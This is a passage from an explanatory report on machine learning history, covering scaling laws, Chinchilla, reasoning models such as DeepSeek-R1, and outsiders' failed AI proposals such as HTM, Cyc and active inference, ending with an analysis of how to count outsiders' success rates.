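| Quantity | Cut in loss from ten times as much | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 16% | About 9,000 times |
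| Data | 20% | About 1,500 times |
| Compute | 11% | About a million times |

These returns look poor, but they held over eight orders of magnitude of compute with no sign of flattening, so researchers could predict how much compute a better model would need. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in predicting words could hide sudden changes in what a model can do.

The shape of the network mattered little. A model with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrow layers. How compute was divided between model size and data mattered more. Kaplan and colleagues found that with ten times the compute, the model should grow about 5.5 times larger and the data only 1.8 times. Model size should grow faster even though data has the larger exponent, because that exponent describes a model that has run short of text and must stop training early. When fresh text is plentiful,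 the loss due to short training falls steeply with further updates, and after a few thousand of them model size becomes the main limit. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. GPT-3, which OpenAI released a few months later, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens.

### DeepMind's correction

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, repeated the exercise at DeepMind with over 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters. One of their three methods fitted the formula

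$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $E$ is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for a small model and the third the penalty for limited training. Training costs about six operations per parameter for each token, two to run the network forwards and four for the backward pass, so $C \approx 6ND$. A fixed budget therefore forces a choice between size and data, and the loss is lowest when

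$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad N \propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}, \quad D \propto C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, both exponents are one half. The three methods estimated the exponent at 0.46 to 0.50 for size and 0.50 to 0.54 for data. Ten times the compute should therefore be enough to train a model about three times as large on about three times as much text.

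Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of compute DeepMind had used for its earlier model Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, about one per parameter. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. It answered 67.5% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, which was more than 7 points better than Gopher, and it cost much less to run.

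The disagreement with OpenAI came largely from how the learning rate was scheduled. Researchers usually reduce it towards the end of a run, which lowers the loss. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models. When they read off the loss partway through a long run, the learning rate was still high, so the loss was higher than a completed short run would have given. This distorted their estimate of how much a given amount of data would lower the loss. Many of their models were also small, with fewer than 100 million parameters, and the trend bends slightly at larger sizes.

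DeepMind's fit had faults too. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) partly reconstructed the data and found that the margins of error on the fitted formula were far narrower than a few hundred training runs could justify. A new fit agreed better with the other two methods, so the advice to increase model size and data together still held.

### What did the physicists add?

At least four of the ten people who wrote the 2020 paper had doctorates in physics. Jared Kaplan had worked on quantum gravity and was still a professor of physics at Johns Hopkins University. Sam McCandlish, who led the research with him, had also been a theoretical physicist, and Tom Henighan had been a physicist before he joined OpenAI. Dario Amodei, who guided the project, had studied networks of neurons for his doctorate at Princeton, where Bialek was one of his advisers. Kaplan, McCandlish and Henighan had worked on machine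 learning for roughly one or two years. Amodei had worked on it for about five, starting at Baidu with a speech recogniser whose error also fell as a power law as the data grew.

Baidu's engineers had already found the power laws, used them to make predictions and noticed that the exponent did not depend on the model's design. They suggested using the curves to catch faulty training runs, set accuracy targets and decide how much hardware to buy. They related error and model size to the amount of data, one application at a time, and gave no rule for dividing a fixed budget.

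Kaplan and colleagues treated the network more as a physicist treats a gas. They compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature without describing individual molecules, and hoped that someone would find the "statistical mechanics" beneath their "thermodynamics". They varied size, data and compute over as wide a range as they could and looked for quantities that made no difference. They also checked the laws against one another. The compute exponent they calculated from the way loss fell during training, 0.054, was close to the 0.050 they had measured directly. They then extrapolated the laws until they conflicted, at around a trillion parameters, and concluded that at least one had to fail by then.

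These habits probably explain why the paper read like a law of nature and why it gave people the confidence to extrapolate. But the paper still contained an error, and comparing the calculated and measured exponents could not reveal it, because both came from runs with the same schedule. Catching the mistake took knowledge of how people train networks. Baidu had found that data should grow faster than model size, OpenAI found that it should grow more slowly, and DeepMind found that the two should grow at the same rate. Baidu's question was slightly different, since it looked for the best model for each dataset and set no limit on compute.

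OpenAI could also act on its result, because several of the researchers who found it went on to build GPT-3 with a budget few groups had. Baidu's paper might now be the famous one if the company had trained a language model a hundred times larger than its rivals' in 2018.

### The bitter lesson

In 2019, the year before the OpenAI paper, Richard Sutton argued in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that can use more computation had beaten methods that build in human knowledge. In chess, researchers spent years trying to encode what grandmasters understand, but the programs that won did so by searching enormous numbers of positions. Sutton saw the same pattern in speech recognition and computer vision. He wrote that building in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but eventually stops helping and can get in the way. Methods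 that use computation catch up because computation keeps getting cheaper.

Scaling laws quantify half of this argument, that a general method keeps improving with compute, over the range people have measured. They also show how much compute a better design can save. With a compute exponent of 0.05, a design that lowers the loss by 5% gives the same improvement as using $0.95^{-20} \approx 2.8$ times the compute. Even the 3% difference that Kaplan and colleagues found between network shapes is equivalent to about 1.8 times the compute. The flatter the curve, the more compute a small improvement saves, so ideas about design have become more valuable as models have grown.

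The transformer fits Sutton's lesson only in part. It assumes less about language than a recurrent network, which has to process words in order. But people still designed it, and it won by making better use of the available chips. Convolutional networks are harder for Sutton to explain, because weight sharing builds in the knowledge that an object looks the same wherever it appears, and this was useful for decades.

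Sutton's argument seems to favour outsiders, because the specialists lost in chess, speech and vision, but it also counts against the knowledge outsiders usually bring from other subjects, such as grammar, perception or the brain. He thought researchers should stop building their theories of how minds work into their systems. If he is right, the useful outsiders are those who bring methods of measurement or calculation, as Kaplan did, and experts on human thought have less to offer. The psychologists who inspired Sutton's own work are a counterexample, although he took from them a general learning rule rather than facts about any particular task. Sutton has since said that language models are a doubtful illustration of his lesson, because they learn from what people have written rather than from their own experience.

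### Learning from checkable answers

Language models do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps. A group at Google including Jason Wei showed in 2022 that a few worked examples in the prompt are enough to make them do this. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to produce long chains of reasoning before answering, but it did not publish the method. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, compared with 12% for its previous model, GPT-4o.

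The Chinese company DeepSeek published one in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, that started from an ordinary language model and learned from problems whose answers a program can check, either by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or by running code against tests. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, notes that the only other reward was for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. This stage used no examples of good reasoning and no human ratings.

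For each problem the model writes a group of answers. If answer $k$ earns reward $r_k$, its advantage is

$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Training then changes the weights $\theta$ roughly by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta \sum_k A_k\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\text{answer } k)$$

The last factor is the direction to move the weights to make answer $k$ more probable. If two of eight answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, then $\bar r = 0.25$ and $\sigma = 0.43$. The right answers have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones $-0.58$, so the model becomes more likely to write answers like the right ones. The real procedure also limits how far the weights can move in one step. It is based on a rule that Ronald Williams, a co-author of Rumelhart and Hinton, published in 1992. Unlike temporal-difference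 learning, the rule works without a prediction of success at every step.

Some attempts happen to include more working, or a check that catches a mistake, and these are right more often. Training makes such habits more common. R1-Zero's answers grew longer as it trained, and its score on the same olympiad exam rose from about 16% to over 70%. But if all eight answers are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that problem. So the method works only on a model that already solves some of the problems by luck. This is probably why a rule from 1992 didn't produce reasoning models until a decade of scaling had made language models good enough.

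It also needs problems with checkable answers, so it suits mathematics and programming better than history or advice. R1-Zero had faults that the checks didn't penalise, such as mixing languages and writing text that was hard to follow. To train its final model, R1, DeepSeek alternated reinforcement learning with training on selected examples, about 800,000 of them at one stage, and only later added rewards based on people's preferences.

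### A hedge fund's laboratory

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund in Hangzhou that used machine learning to trade shares. Liang Wenfeng, who co-founded the fund, had studied electronic engineering at Zhejiang University. The fund had reportedly bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their export to China in 2022. Liang set up DeepSeek in 2023 with the fund's money.

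DeepSeek belongs to a hedge fund, High-Flyer, an unusual owner for a laboratory, and DeepSeek's success surprised many people in the American industry. Its researchers had more conventional backgrounds. Daya Guo, the first person named on the R1 paper, had a doctorate in computer science and had worked with Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing. Much of the staff came straight from computing departments at Chinese universities. High-Flyer's role resembles that of CIFAR in the 2000s, though High-Flyer supplied far more money and needed less patience.

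OpenAI's reasoning team was even closer to the centre of the field. Its leaders included Łukasz Kaiser, who co-wrote the transformer paper, and Wei had joined from Google. The team combined reinforcement learning with large language models, two established methods that OpenAI already used.

### Where scaling research stands in 2026

Predicting a model's loss is now routine engineering. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI accurately predicted its final loss by fitting a curve to models that had used up to 10,000 times less compute. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described the prediction but withheld the model's size and training compute. The largest companies have since published little about their own scaling laws, and outside researchers still rely mainly on the scaling results published in 2020 and 2022.

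*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook treatment, still explains the subject through Kaplan's laws and Chinchilla's. Companies now often train small models on far more than Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but it ignores the cost of using the model afterwards. A model half the size costs about half as much to run per word, so if millions of people will use it, the extra training pays for itself. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested how much errors in DeepMind's parameter counts could have affected its results, and found that the main advice held up well.

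Reasoning models have made it harder to decide how to use compute. A company can now divide it among predicting text, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning each time someone asks a question, but there is no public formula for the split. There is also no agreed explanation of the exponents in scaling laws. Physicists are still looking for the theory that Kaplan and colleagues hoped for, and *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (2025) studies scaling laws using a method that physicists developed to explain why very different materials behave alike near a change of state.

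### Converts and company laboratories

| Figure | Highest degree | Post | Time on the problem before the result | Where published | Source of the central idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahdanau | Master's student | Jacobs University Bremen and Montreal | Under a year | Preprint, then machine learning conference | Word matching in translation |
| Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues | Computer science or related (two doctorates) | Google | About three years (Uszkoreit), months (Shazeer) | NIPS | Attention in translation |
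| Cortes | Computer science | Bell Laboratories | Unclear | NIPS | Learning theory |
| Hestness | Computer science | Baidu | Unclear | Preprint | Learning curves |
| Kaplan and McCandlish | Physics | Johns Hopkins (Kaplan) and OpenAI | One or two years | Preprint | Power laws and learning curves |
| Hoffmann | Applied mathematics | DeepMind | Under two years | NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) | Kaplan's laws |
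| The o1 team | Mostly computer science | OpenAI | Unclear | Company announcement | Reinforcement learning and written reasoning |
| Guo | Computer science | DeepSeek | Probably about a year | Preprint, then *Nature* | The same |

Kaplan is the clearest convert in the table, and his case supports the view that newcomers notice what specialists miss. Machine learning researchers knew that larger models did better, but few had thought it worth measuring how much better across so wide a range. Such measurements were not new to the field, though. Cortes's group, which included two physicists, had made them in 1993, and Baidu had made them again without any obvious help from physics.

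Without Kaplan and McCandlish, someone would very likely have published a budget rule for language models within a few years. Hoffmann's group had the means, but they started from Kaplan's paper and might otherwise have asked the question later. The physicists probably affected timing most, because their curves gave OpenAI a reason to build GPT-3 at a size most of the field would have thought wasteful.

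## Which outsiders' proposals failed, and how should they be counted?

So far, this report has included only episodes that changed machine learning or came close. Kaplan and McCandlish came from physics and had their scaling laws within about two years. Other people came from neuroscience, immunology and mathematical physics with equally large claims about intelligence, and most machine learning researchers ignored them. An estimate of how often outsiders succeed has to include these people.

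A proposal counts as abandoned if people have stopped pursuing its original aim, absorbed if other researchers use parts of it for their own purposes, and undecided if work on it continues and no test has settled its value.

### Theories of the cortex

Jeff Hawkins, an electrical engineer, founded the handheld computer company Palm. He wanted to study intelligence from the early 1980s, but MIT rejected his application and Berkeley's biophysics programme turned down his thesis proposal. In *On Intelligence* (2004), he argued that every part of the cortex runs the same algorithm, which stores sequences and predicts what comes next, and that engineers could build intelligent machines by copying it. He co-founded Numenta in 2005 to build such machines.

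Numenta's version, hierarchical temporal memory (HTM), represents each input by switching on about 2% of a large set of cells. Which cells switch on depends partly on what came before. After learning the sequences A-B-C-D and X-B-C-Y, the network uses different cells for C after A-B than for C after X-B, so it predicts D in the first case and Y in the second. It learns by strengthening connections from cells that were active a moment earlier, much as Hebb proposed, without labels or backpropagation.

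In 2016 Numenta's researchers used HTM to forecast taxi demand in New York, and it was about as accurate as a recurrent neural network. HTM also did best on a benchmark for spotting anomalies in streams of data, but Numenta had designed that benchmark. In 2021 the computer scientists Renjie Wu and Eamonn Keogh argued that it and several similar ones were too flawed to support such comparisons. HTM had no comparable success in vision or language, and Numenta eventually stopped developing it.

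Hawkins moved on to a theory in which each small column of the cortex learns models of whole objects through movement. Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025), in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, tested the first program based on it, called Monty. Monty examines an object through a small moving window, as a person might feel a mug with one fingertip. At each stop, it records the shape of the surface and where that surface lies on a three-dimensional map of the object. To recognise an object later, it keeps many hypotheses about the object's identity, its orientation and which point is in view. After each movement, it raises the scores of hypotheses that fit what it finds and lowers the others. If the leading candidates are a mug and a soup can, it moves to where the mug's handle should be.

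Monty learned 77 household objects in a simulator, from 14 angles each. It identified 98.6% correctly from the same angles and 93.0% from random new ones. With new angles, noisy sensors and every surface the same blue, it identified 73.1%, compared with 1.3% for guessing. Leadholm and colleagues also claim that it learns faster and with less computation than current deep learning systems. But Monty saw one isolated object at a time, with a depth sensor, and the researchers gave it each object's identity and orientation during training.

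*The Thousand Brains Project* (2024), the group's white paper, calls Monty a simple first version and predicts that its principles will be the foundation for "a new type of AI". In January 2025 Numenta made the project an independent nonprofit with seven full-time employees and Hawkins as an adviser. HTM therefore counts as abandoned, and its successor as undecided.

Gerald Edelman, who won a Nobel Prize in 1972 for work on the structure of antibodies, based his theory of the brain on immunology. The body makes a huge variety of antibodies in advance, and an infection causes the ones that fit it to multiply. In *Neural Darwinism* (1987), Edelman proposed that the developing brain likewise produces many varied groups of neurons, and that experience strengthens the groups that respond usefully. If he was right, a machine could learn to sort the world into categories without a program or a teacher.

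Edelman's institute in California built robots to test his theory. One of them, Darwin X, learned to find a hidden platform in a room by using markings on the walls. Francis Crick objected in 1989 that the comparison with evolution added little, and suggested the name "neural Edelmanism". Jeffrey Krichmar, who worked on the robots, still defends them as a way to test theories of the brain, because a robot has to cope with a real environment. Machine learning researchers did not take up the approach, and it has been abandoned as a route to intelligent machines.

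Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss university EPFL, thought that simulating the brain in detail would be enough to understand it. In 2009 he said at a TED conference that a human brain could be simulated within ten years. In 2013 the European Union chose his Human Brain Project for a ten-year programme expected to cost about €1 billion. By 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists had signed an open letter criticising the project's narrow aims and its management. After a review, the project's leaders replaced Markram and shifted its focus to shared tools.

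The Human Brain Project cost about €600 million and ended in 2023 without simulating a human brain. The best-known simulation from Markram's separate Swiss project, published in 2015, covered about 31,000 neurons of a rat's cortex, and a human brain has nearly three million times as many. Katrin Amunts, who became the European project's scientific director, cites its detailed brain atlas as an achievement, and its data services continue under the name EBRAINS. Neuroscientists have adopted the tools, but the original aim has been abandoned.

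### Friston's active inference

Karl Friston trained in medicine and psychiatry and became famous for statistical methods that neuroscientists use to analyse brain scans. He proposed in the 2000s that perception, learning and action all reduce one quantity, the free energy

$$F = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(s)\,\|\,p(s\mid o)\big] - \ln p(o)$$

where $o$ is what the senses receive, $s$ is the hidden cause, $q(s)$ is the brain's belief about that cause and $p$ is its model of the world. The first term measures how far the belief is from the best possible one. The second is the surprise, which is large when the model gives the observation a low probability. An animal can reduce $F$ by revising its beliefs, or by acting to bring about the observations it expects, as when it moves into the shade to keep its temperature normal. Machine learning researchers already used this quantity. With its sign reversed,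 it is the lower bound with which Hinton and colleagues justified training networks layer by layer.

Active inference applies the idea to planning. The agent prefers actions that it expects to produce good outcomes and reduce its uncertainty. Suppose a reward has a utility of 0 and its absence a utility of −1. A familiar button gives a reward 60% of the time, so its expected utility is −0.4, and the agent learns nothing by pressing it. A new button gives a reward either always or never, with equal probability. Its expected utility is −0.5, but one press reveals which kind it is, and the agent values this information at $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The new button's total is 0.19, so the agent tries it first and returns to the familiar one only if the new one gives no reward.

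*AXIOM* (2025) acknowledges that earlier applications of active inference stayed small and relied on assumptions designed for a single task. It describes an agent from VERSES, a company where Friston is chief scientist. The agent divides a video game's screen into objects, learns simple rules for how they move and collide, and uses those rules to plan ahead. The researchers compared the agent with two strong deep learning programs, BBF and DreamerV3, on ten simple games of their own design. Each program had only 10,000 steps to learn a game.

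| Game | AXIOM | AXIOM without information gain | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −71 | −90 | −114 |
| Bounce | 27 | 8 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −7 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −32 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 190 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 200 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | 207 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 216 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 181 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −43 | −96 | −55 |

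By average score, AXIOM beat both rivals on six games, tied with the better one on two and lost to both on Cross and Drive, contrary to the claim in the text that it did at least as well on every game. It was also far smaller, with at most 1.6 million parameters against DreamerV3's 420 million. The second column shows that removing the reward for information raised the average on eight of the ten games. This is awkward for the theory because that reward is the part most characteristic of active inference, though most of these differences are no larger than the variation between runs. AXIOM's advantage probably comes mainly from its designers' decision to build in the assumption that the world consists of objects.

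Friston compares the free energy principle to the principle of least action in physics, which nobody tests directly because it is a way of writing theories. That is a fair defence of the principle, but active inference has to be judged by whether its programs work. Its supporters are still trying to scale it up, and *JAXbounce* (October 2026) introduces a Pong-like benchmark meant to move it beyond its usual small problems. Whether active inference has failed is undecided.

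### Penrose's quantum mind

Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist at Oxford, argued that no computer could have a mind like ours. His argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) starts from Kurt Gödel's theorem of 1931. For any consistent set of rules $F$ that covers arithmetic, there is a true statement $G$ that $F$ cannot prove. Penrose said that a human mathematician can see that $G$ is true. He concluded that human understanding does something that $F$ doesn't do, and that since this holds for every $F$, no set of rules can capture human understanding.

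The usual reply is that the mathematician knows only that if $F$ is consistent, then $G$ is true, and $F$ can prove this conditional too. To know that $G$ is true, the mathematician would also have to know that $F$ is consistent, and nobody could check this for rules complicated enough to describe a brain.

Penrose concluded that the brain must use physics that no computer can simulate. With Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthetist, he located it in microtubules, the tiny tubes that give cells their structure. They proposed that gravity makes quantum states in the tubes collapse after about $\hbar/E_G$, where $E_G$ measures the gravitational difference between the possible states. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that the warmth of the brain would destroy such states in less than a trillionth of a second, far too quickly to affect a neuron. Hameroff and colleagues replied that the time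 could be up to a ten-thousandth of a second. An experiment under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy later looked for the radiation that such collapses should emit, and ruled out the simplest version. Supporters cite a 2024 study in which rats given a drug that stabilises microtubules took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic.

Penrose's theory of consciousness is formally undecided, though most neuroscientists reject it, and it has produced no machine learning method. Penrose also held that no computer could even imitate everything a conscious person does, so machines' achievements in mathematics are relevant to his claim. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since the 1930s, and language models have since found new proofs.

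### Cyc and the Fifth Generation

Insiders have failed on the same scale. Doug Lenat had a Stanford doctorate in computer science. According to Cycorp, the company he founded, he was also a professor at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon and won the field's Computers and Thought Award. In 1984 he began Cyc, an attempt to write down common sense in logic. He thought expert systems failed because they lacked the everyday knowledge that nobody bothers to state, such as "You have to be awake to eat" (Lenat, 1995). He expected Cyc to learn the rest by reading once it knew enough.

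Lenat and Marcus (2023) explain how Cyc reasons in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*. Given that a person sees their daughter take her first step, Cyc can infer that the person is probably smiling. It combines the rules that a daughter is a child, that people love their children, that a first step is an achievement, that loved ones' achievements make people happy, and that happy people smile. Cyc can print out every step of this reasoning, which a language model cannot reliably do for its own answers.

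Building Cyc took about 2,000 person-years and tens of millions of hand-written statements. Its logic could express nearly anything that people say, including what one person thinks another believes, but general reasoning in it was too slow to be practical. Lenat's team added more than 1,100 specialised reasoning programs, such as one for balancing chemical equations, and kept the general theorem prover as a last resort. When Lenat noticed that over a million consecutive attempts to use the prover had run out of time, the team switched it off, which made Cyc slightly faster.

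Cyc's makers said in 2016 that it was ready for commercial use (MIT Technology Review, *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work*). Yuxi Liu, in an essay excerpted in Tsai's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), puts its cost at $200 million and concludes that the promised breakthrough never came. Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc in its early years, disagrees. In Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*, he says that techniques rooted in Cyc, such as ways of representing context, have touched most people's lives. Lenat and Marcus proposed using Cyc to check the output of language models. Others have adopted some of Cyc's methods, but no later project on its scale has tried to write down all of common sense by hand.

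Japan's Fifth Generation project, which the government launched in 1982, was also based on logic. Kazuhiro Fuchi, an engineer, led a Tokyo institute that spent about $400 million over ten years on parallel computers designed for fast logical inference. Its planners hoped for machines that would understand speech, translate languages and give expert advice. The institute built fast parallel inference machines, but ordinary workstations were improving so quickly that few people had a reason to buy specialized ones, and the applications never arrived. Fuchi maintained that the project had met its real aim of developing parallel logic programming technology. The project counts as abandoned. Its planners were right that AI would need parallel hardware, but wrong about what the hardware should calculate. The project also helped create Cyc, which Lenat started at a Texas consortium that American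 companies had formed to compete with Japan.

### The philosopher who was mostly right

Hubert Dreyfus was teaching philosophy at MIT when the RAND Corporation asked him to assess artificial intelligence research. He published *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* in 1965 and a book, *What Computers Can't Do*, in 1972. Drawing on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, he argued that people mostly cope with the world through skill and a sense of what matters, which come from having a body and a life among other people. If so, researchers could never reduce common sense to a list of facts and rules, because people do not use one. He predicted that symbolic AI would do well on narrow problems and then stall.

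MIT researchers responded to Dreyfus with scorn. Papert wrote a rebuttal subtitled "A Budget of Fallacies", and the group enjoyed it when a chess program beat Dreyfus in 1967. But symbolic AI did stall, largely on common sense. Dreyfus criticised Cyc at length in a 1992 edition of his book, when Lenat was still predicting success. *Between the Booms*, a history column in *Communications of the ACM*, similarly observes that we would still be waiting for usable speech recognition if it had depended on encoding background knowledge.

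Dreyfus was less successful at predicting what would work instead. He was more sympathetic to neural networks, but doubted that they would generalise as people do unless they shared human needs and a human body. Language models have no body and handle a great deal of common sense, though they learned it from text written by people with bodies. He also had an easier task than Hawkins or Friston, because most research programmes fall short of their founders' hopes and a critic who predicts failure will usually be right. Dreyfus still deserves more credit than that, because he gave his reason in advance and it was close to the reason Cyc failed.

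| Figure | Highest degree | Post | Time on the problem before the proposal | Where published | Source of the central idea | State in 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkins | Electrical engineering (bachelor's) | Own institute, then Numenta | About 20 years | Book | Anatomy of the cortex | HTM abandoned, Monty undecided |
| Edelman | Medicine and physical chemistry | Rockefeller University | About ten years | Book | Immunology | Abandoned |
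| Markram | Neuroscience | EPFL | About eight years | Grant proposal | Brain simulation | Aim abandoned, tools absorbed |
| Friston | Medicine | University College London | Unclear | Neuroscience journals | Statistics and physics | Undecided |
| Penrose | Mathematics | Mathematics, Oxford | Unclear | Book | Gödel's theorem and quantum theory | Undecided |
| Lenat | Computer science | Industry consortium, then Cycorp | About ten years | AI journals | Logic | Partly absorbed |
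| Fuchi | Engineering | Government-backed institute, Tokyo | Unclear | Government programme | Logic programming | Abandoned |
| Dreyfus | Philosophy | MIT, then Berkeley | A few years | RAND report and book | Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty | Criticism largely accepted |

### Survivorship bias

A history of breakthroughs can suffer from survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that lasted. For example, the average past return of the investment funds open today is higher than investors as a whole received, because funds that lose money usually close. Similarly, histories of machine learning include Hopfield, who left solid-state physics and changed neural networks, but not the physicists who made similar moves and produced nothing that anyone remembers.

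Even prominent failures are quickly forgotten. In a 1996 textbook, the philosopher Andy Clark named artificial life as one of the three main approaches to AI, alongside symbolic AI and connectionism. Artificial life borrowed heavily from biology, and the ecologist Tom Ray wrote one of its best-known programs, in which pieces of software copied themselves and competed for processor time. According to Communications of the ACM, it fizzled as a unified field, and historians who work backwards from today's methods have no reason to mention it.

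People forget the failures of both insiders and outsiders, so survivorship bias makes outsiders look better relative to insiders only if outsiders' failures are more likely to be forgotten.

### Two different questions

People who argue about outsiders often mix up the share of breakthroughs that came from outsiders with the chance that an outsider's attempt succeeds. Suppose that over some period outsiders made 200 serious attempts to change a field and 4 succeeded, while insiders made 2,000 attempts and 20 succeeded. Outsiders then made 4 of the 24 breakthroughs, or 17%, which sounds like a victory for insiders. But 2% of the outsiders' attempts succeeded and only 1% of the insiders', so an outsider's attempt was twice as likely to work. The figures are related by

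$$\frac{\text{outside breakthroughs}}{\text{inside breakthroughs}} = \frac{\text{outside attempts}}{\text{inside attempts}} \times \frac{\text{outside success rate}}{\text{inside success rate}}$$

which here is $0.2 = 0.1 \times 2$. A historian who counts breakthroughs learns only the left-hand side. Different numbers of attempts can reverse the conclusion.

| Case | Outside attempts | Outside successes | Inside attempts | Inside successes | Outsiders' share of breakthroughs | Success rate, outside and inside |
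|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 | 4 | 2,000 | 20 | 17% | 2% and 1% |
| More failed outsiders | 800 | 4 | 2,000 | 20 | 17% | 0.5% and 1% |
| Outsiders dominate | 3,000 | 15 | 900 | 9 | 63% | 0.5% and 1% |

The "original" and "more failed outsiders" cases have identical breakthroughs, so a history of the field would read the same in both. The second case adds 600 forgotten outsiders whose attempts failed. Outsiders still make most of the breakthroughs in that case, but each of their attempts is half as likely to succeed as an insider's. With 4 outside successes and an inside success rate of 1%, the two groups have equal success rates at 400 outside attempts.

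Even exact counts might not show whether outsiders succeed more often than insiders, because breakthroughs are rare. If outsiders had the same 1% chance of success as insiders, 200 attempts by outsiders would still produce four or more successes about one time in seven.

Nobody knows how many outsiders' proposals failed. A neuroscientist who gives up on a learning algorithm after three years usually goes back to neuroscience, often without publishing anything about the attempt. Insiders' failures are better recorded, since a doctoral student whose method fails may still write a thesis about it. This difference probably makes outsiders look more successful than they are. But outsiders can also look less successful than they are, because those who succeed often become insiders. A physicist who makes a major contribution soon has a machine learning job and students, and later writers may count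 them as part of the field, while one who fails is still counted as a physicist.

It is also unclear what counts as one attempt. Cyc could count as a single attempt or as 2,000 person-years of attempts, and the Human Brain Project employed hundreds of scientists. Markram and Edelman each count as one failure, although Markram's was much larger in euros spent. The count also depends on when it is made. A careful historian would have listed neural networks among the failures in 1975 or 2003, and judgments of Monty and active inference may also change in the next twenty years.

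The study of 166 posted science challenges is unusual because it recorded the people who tried and lost as well as the winners. Each attempt began when someone submitted a solution and ended when the company that posted the problem accepted or rejected it, but attempts to change a whole field have no such clear start or end.

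## Does the answer change with the definition of an outsider?

Outsiders were responsible for two to eight of the ten successful episodes, depending on the definition of an outsider. This count doesn't show how often outsiders succeed, because that would also require a record of their failures.

### Ten episodes, five tests

The table below classifies each episode by its main figures, the people whose work other researchers took up. An episode is "out" if most of its main figures were outsiders by the test in question, "in" if most were insiders, and "split" if they divide evenly or the evidence is mixed. Only degrees in computing or AI count as inside training. For standing, "out" means that most leading people in AI rejected the approach.

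| Episode and main figures | Training | Post | Venue | Idea | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding of AI: McCarthy, Minsky, Newell, Simon | Out: mathematics, physics, political science | Out: no AI groups existed | Out: engineering journal | Out: logic | In: Shannon signed the proposal |
| Backpropagation: Rumelhart, Hinton, Williams | Out: a psychologist and a mathematician of three | Out: two of three with San Diego's cognitive scientists | Out: *Nature* and a cognitive science book | Out: an engineering rule and calculus | Out: AI's leaders dismissed neural networks |
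| Energy-based models: Hopfield, Hinton, Sejnowski | Out: two physicists of three | Out: two of three in biology or biophysics | Out: *PNAS* and *Cognitive Science* | Out: magnetism | Out: AI's leaders dismissed neural networks |
| Reinforcement learning: Sutton, Barto | In: computing | In: learning research at Amherst and GTE | Split: engineering journal, then *Machine Learning* | Out: animal learning | Split: more neglect than opposition |
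| Convolutional networks: Fukushima, LeCun | Split: electrical engineer, computer scientist | Split: broadcaster, Bell Laboratories | Split: *Biological Cybernetics*, *Neural Computation* | Split: cat vision, gradient training | Split: vision researchers ignored them, neural network researchers did not |
| Statistical turn: Jelinek, Pearl, Vapnik | Out: two electrical engineers and a statistician | In: IBM speech group, UCLA computer science, Bell Laboratories | In: AI and learning theory meetings for two of three | Out: information theory, probability, statistics | Split: reviewers scoffed, DARPA paid |
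| Neural network revival: Hinton, Krizhevsky, Sutskever | In: AI and computer science | In: computer science, Toronto | In: NIPS | In: LeCun's design of 1989 | Out: most leading researchers had given up on neural networks |
| Transformer: the Google team | In: computing | In: Google | In: NIPS | In: attention in translation | In: reviewers liked it |
| Scaling laws: Kaplan, McCandlish | Out: physics | In: OpenAI, though Kaplan kept a physics chair | In: preprint for machine learning researchers | In: learning curves | In: a leading laboratory backed it |
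| Reasoning models: OpenAI and DeepSeek teams | In: mostly computing | In: AI laboratories | In: company report and preprint | In: reinforcement learning | In: leading laboratories backed it |
| **Out** | **5** | **3** | **3** | **5** | **3** |
| **Split** | **1** | **1** | **2** | **1** | **3** |
| **In** | **4** | **6** | **5** | **4** | **4** |

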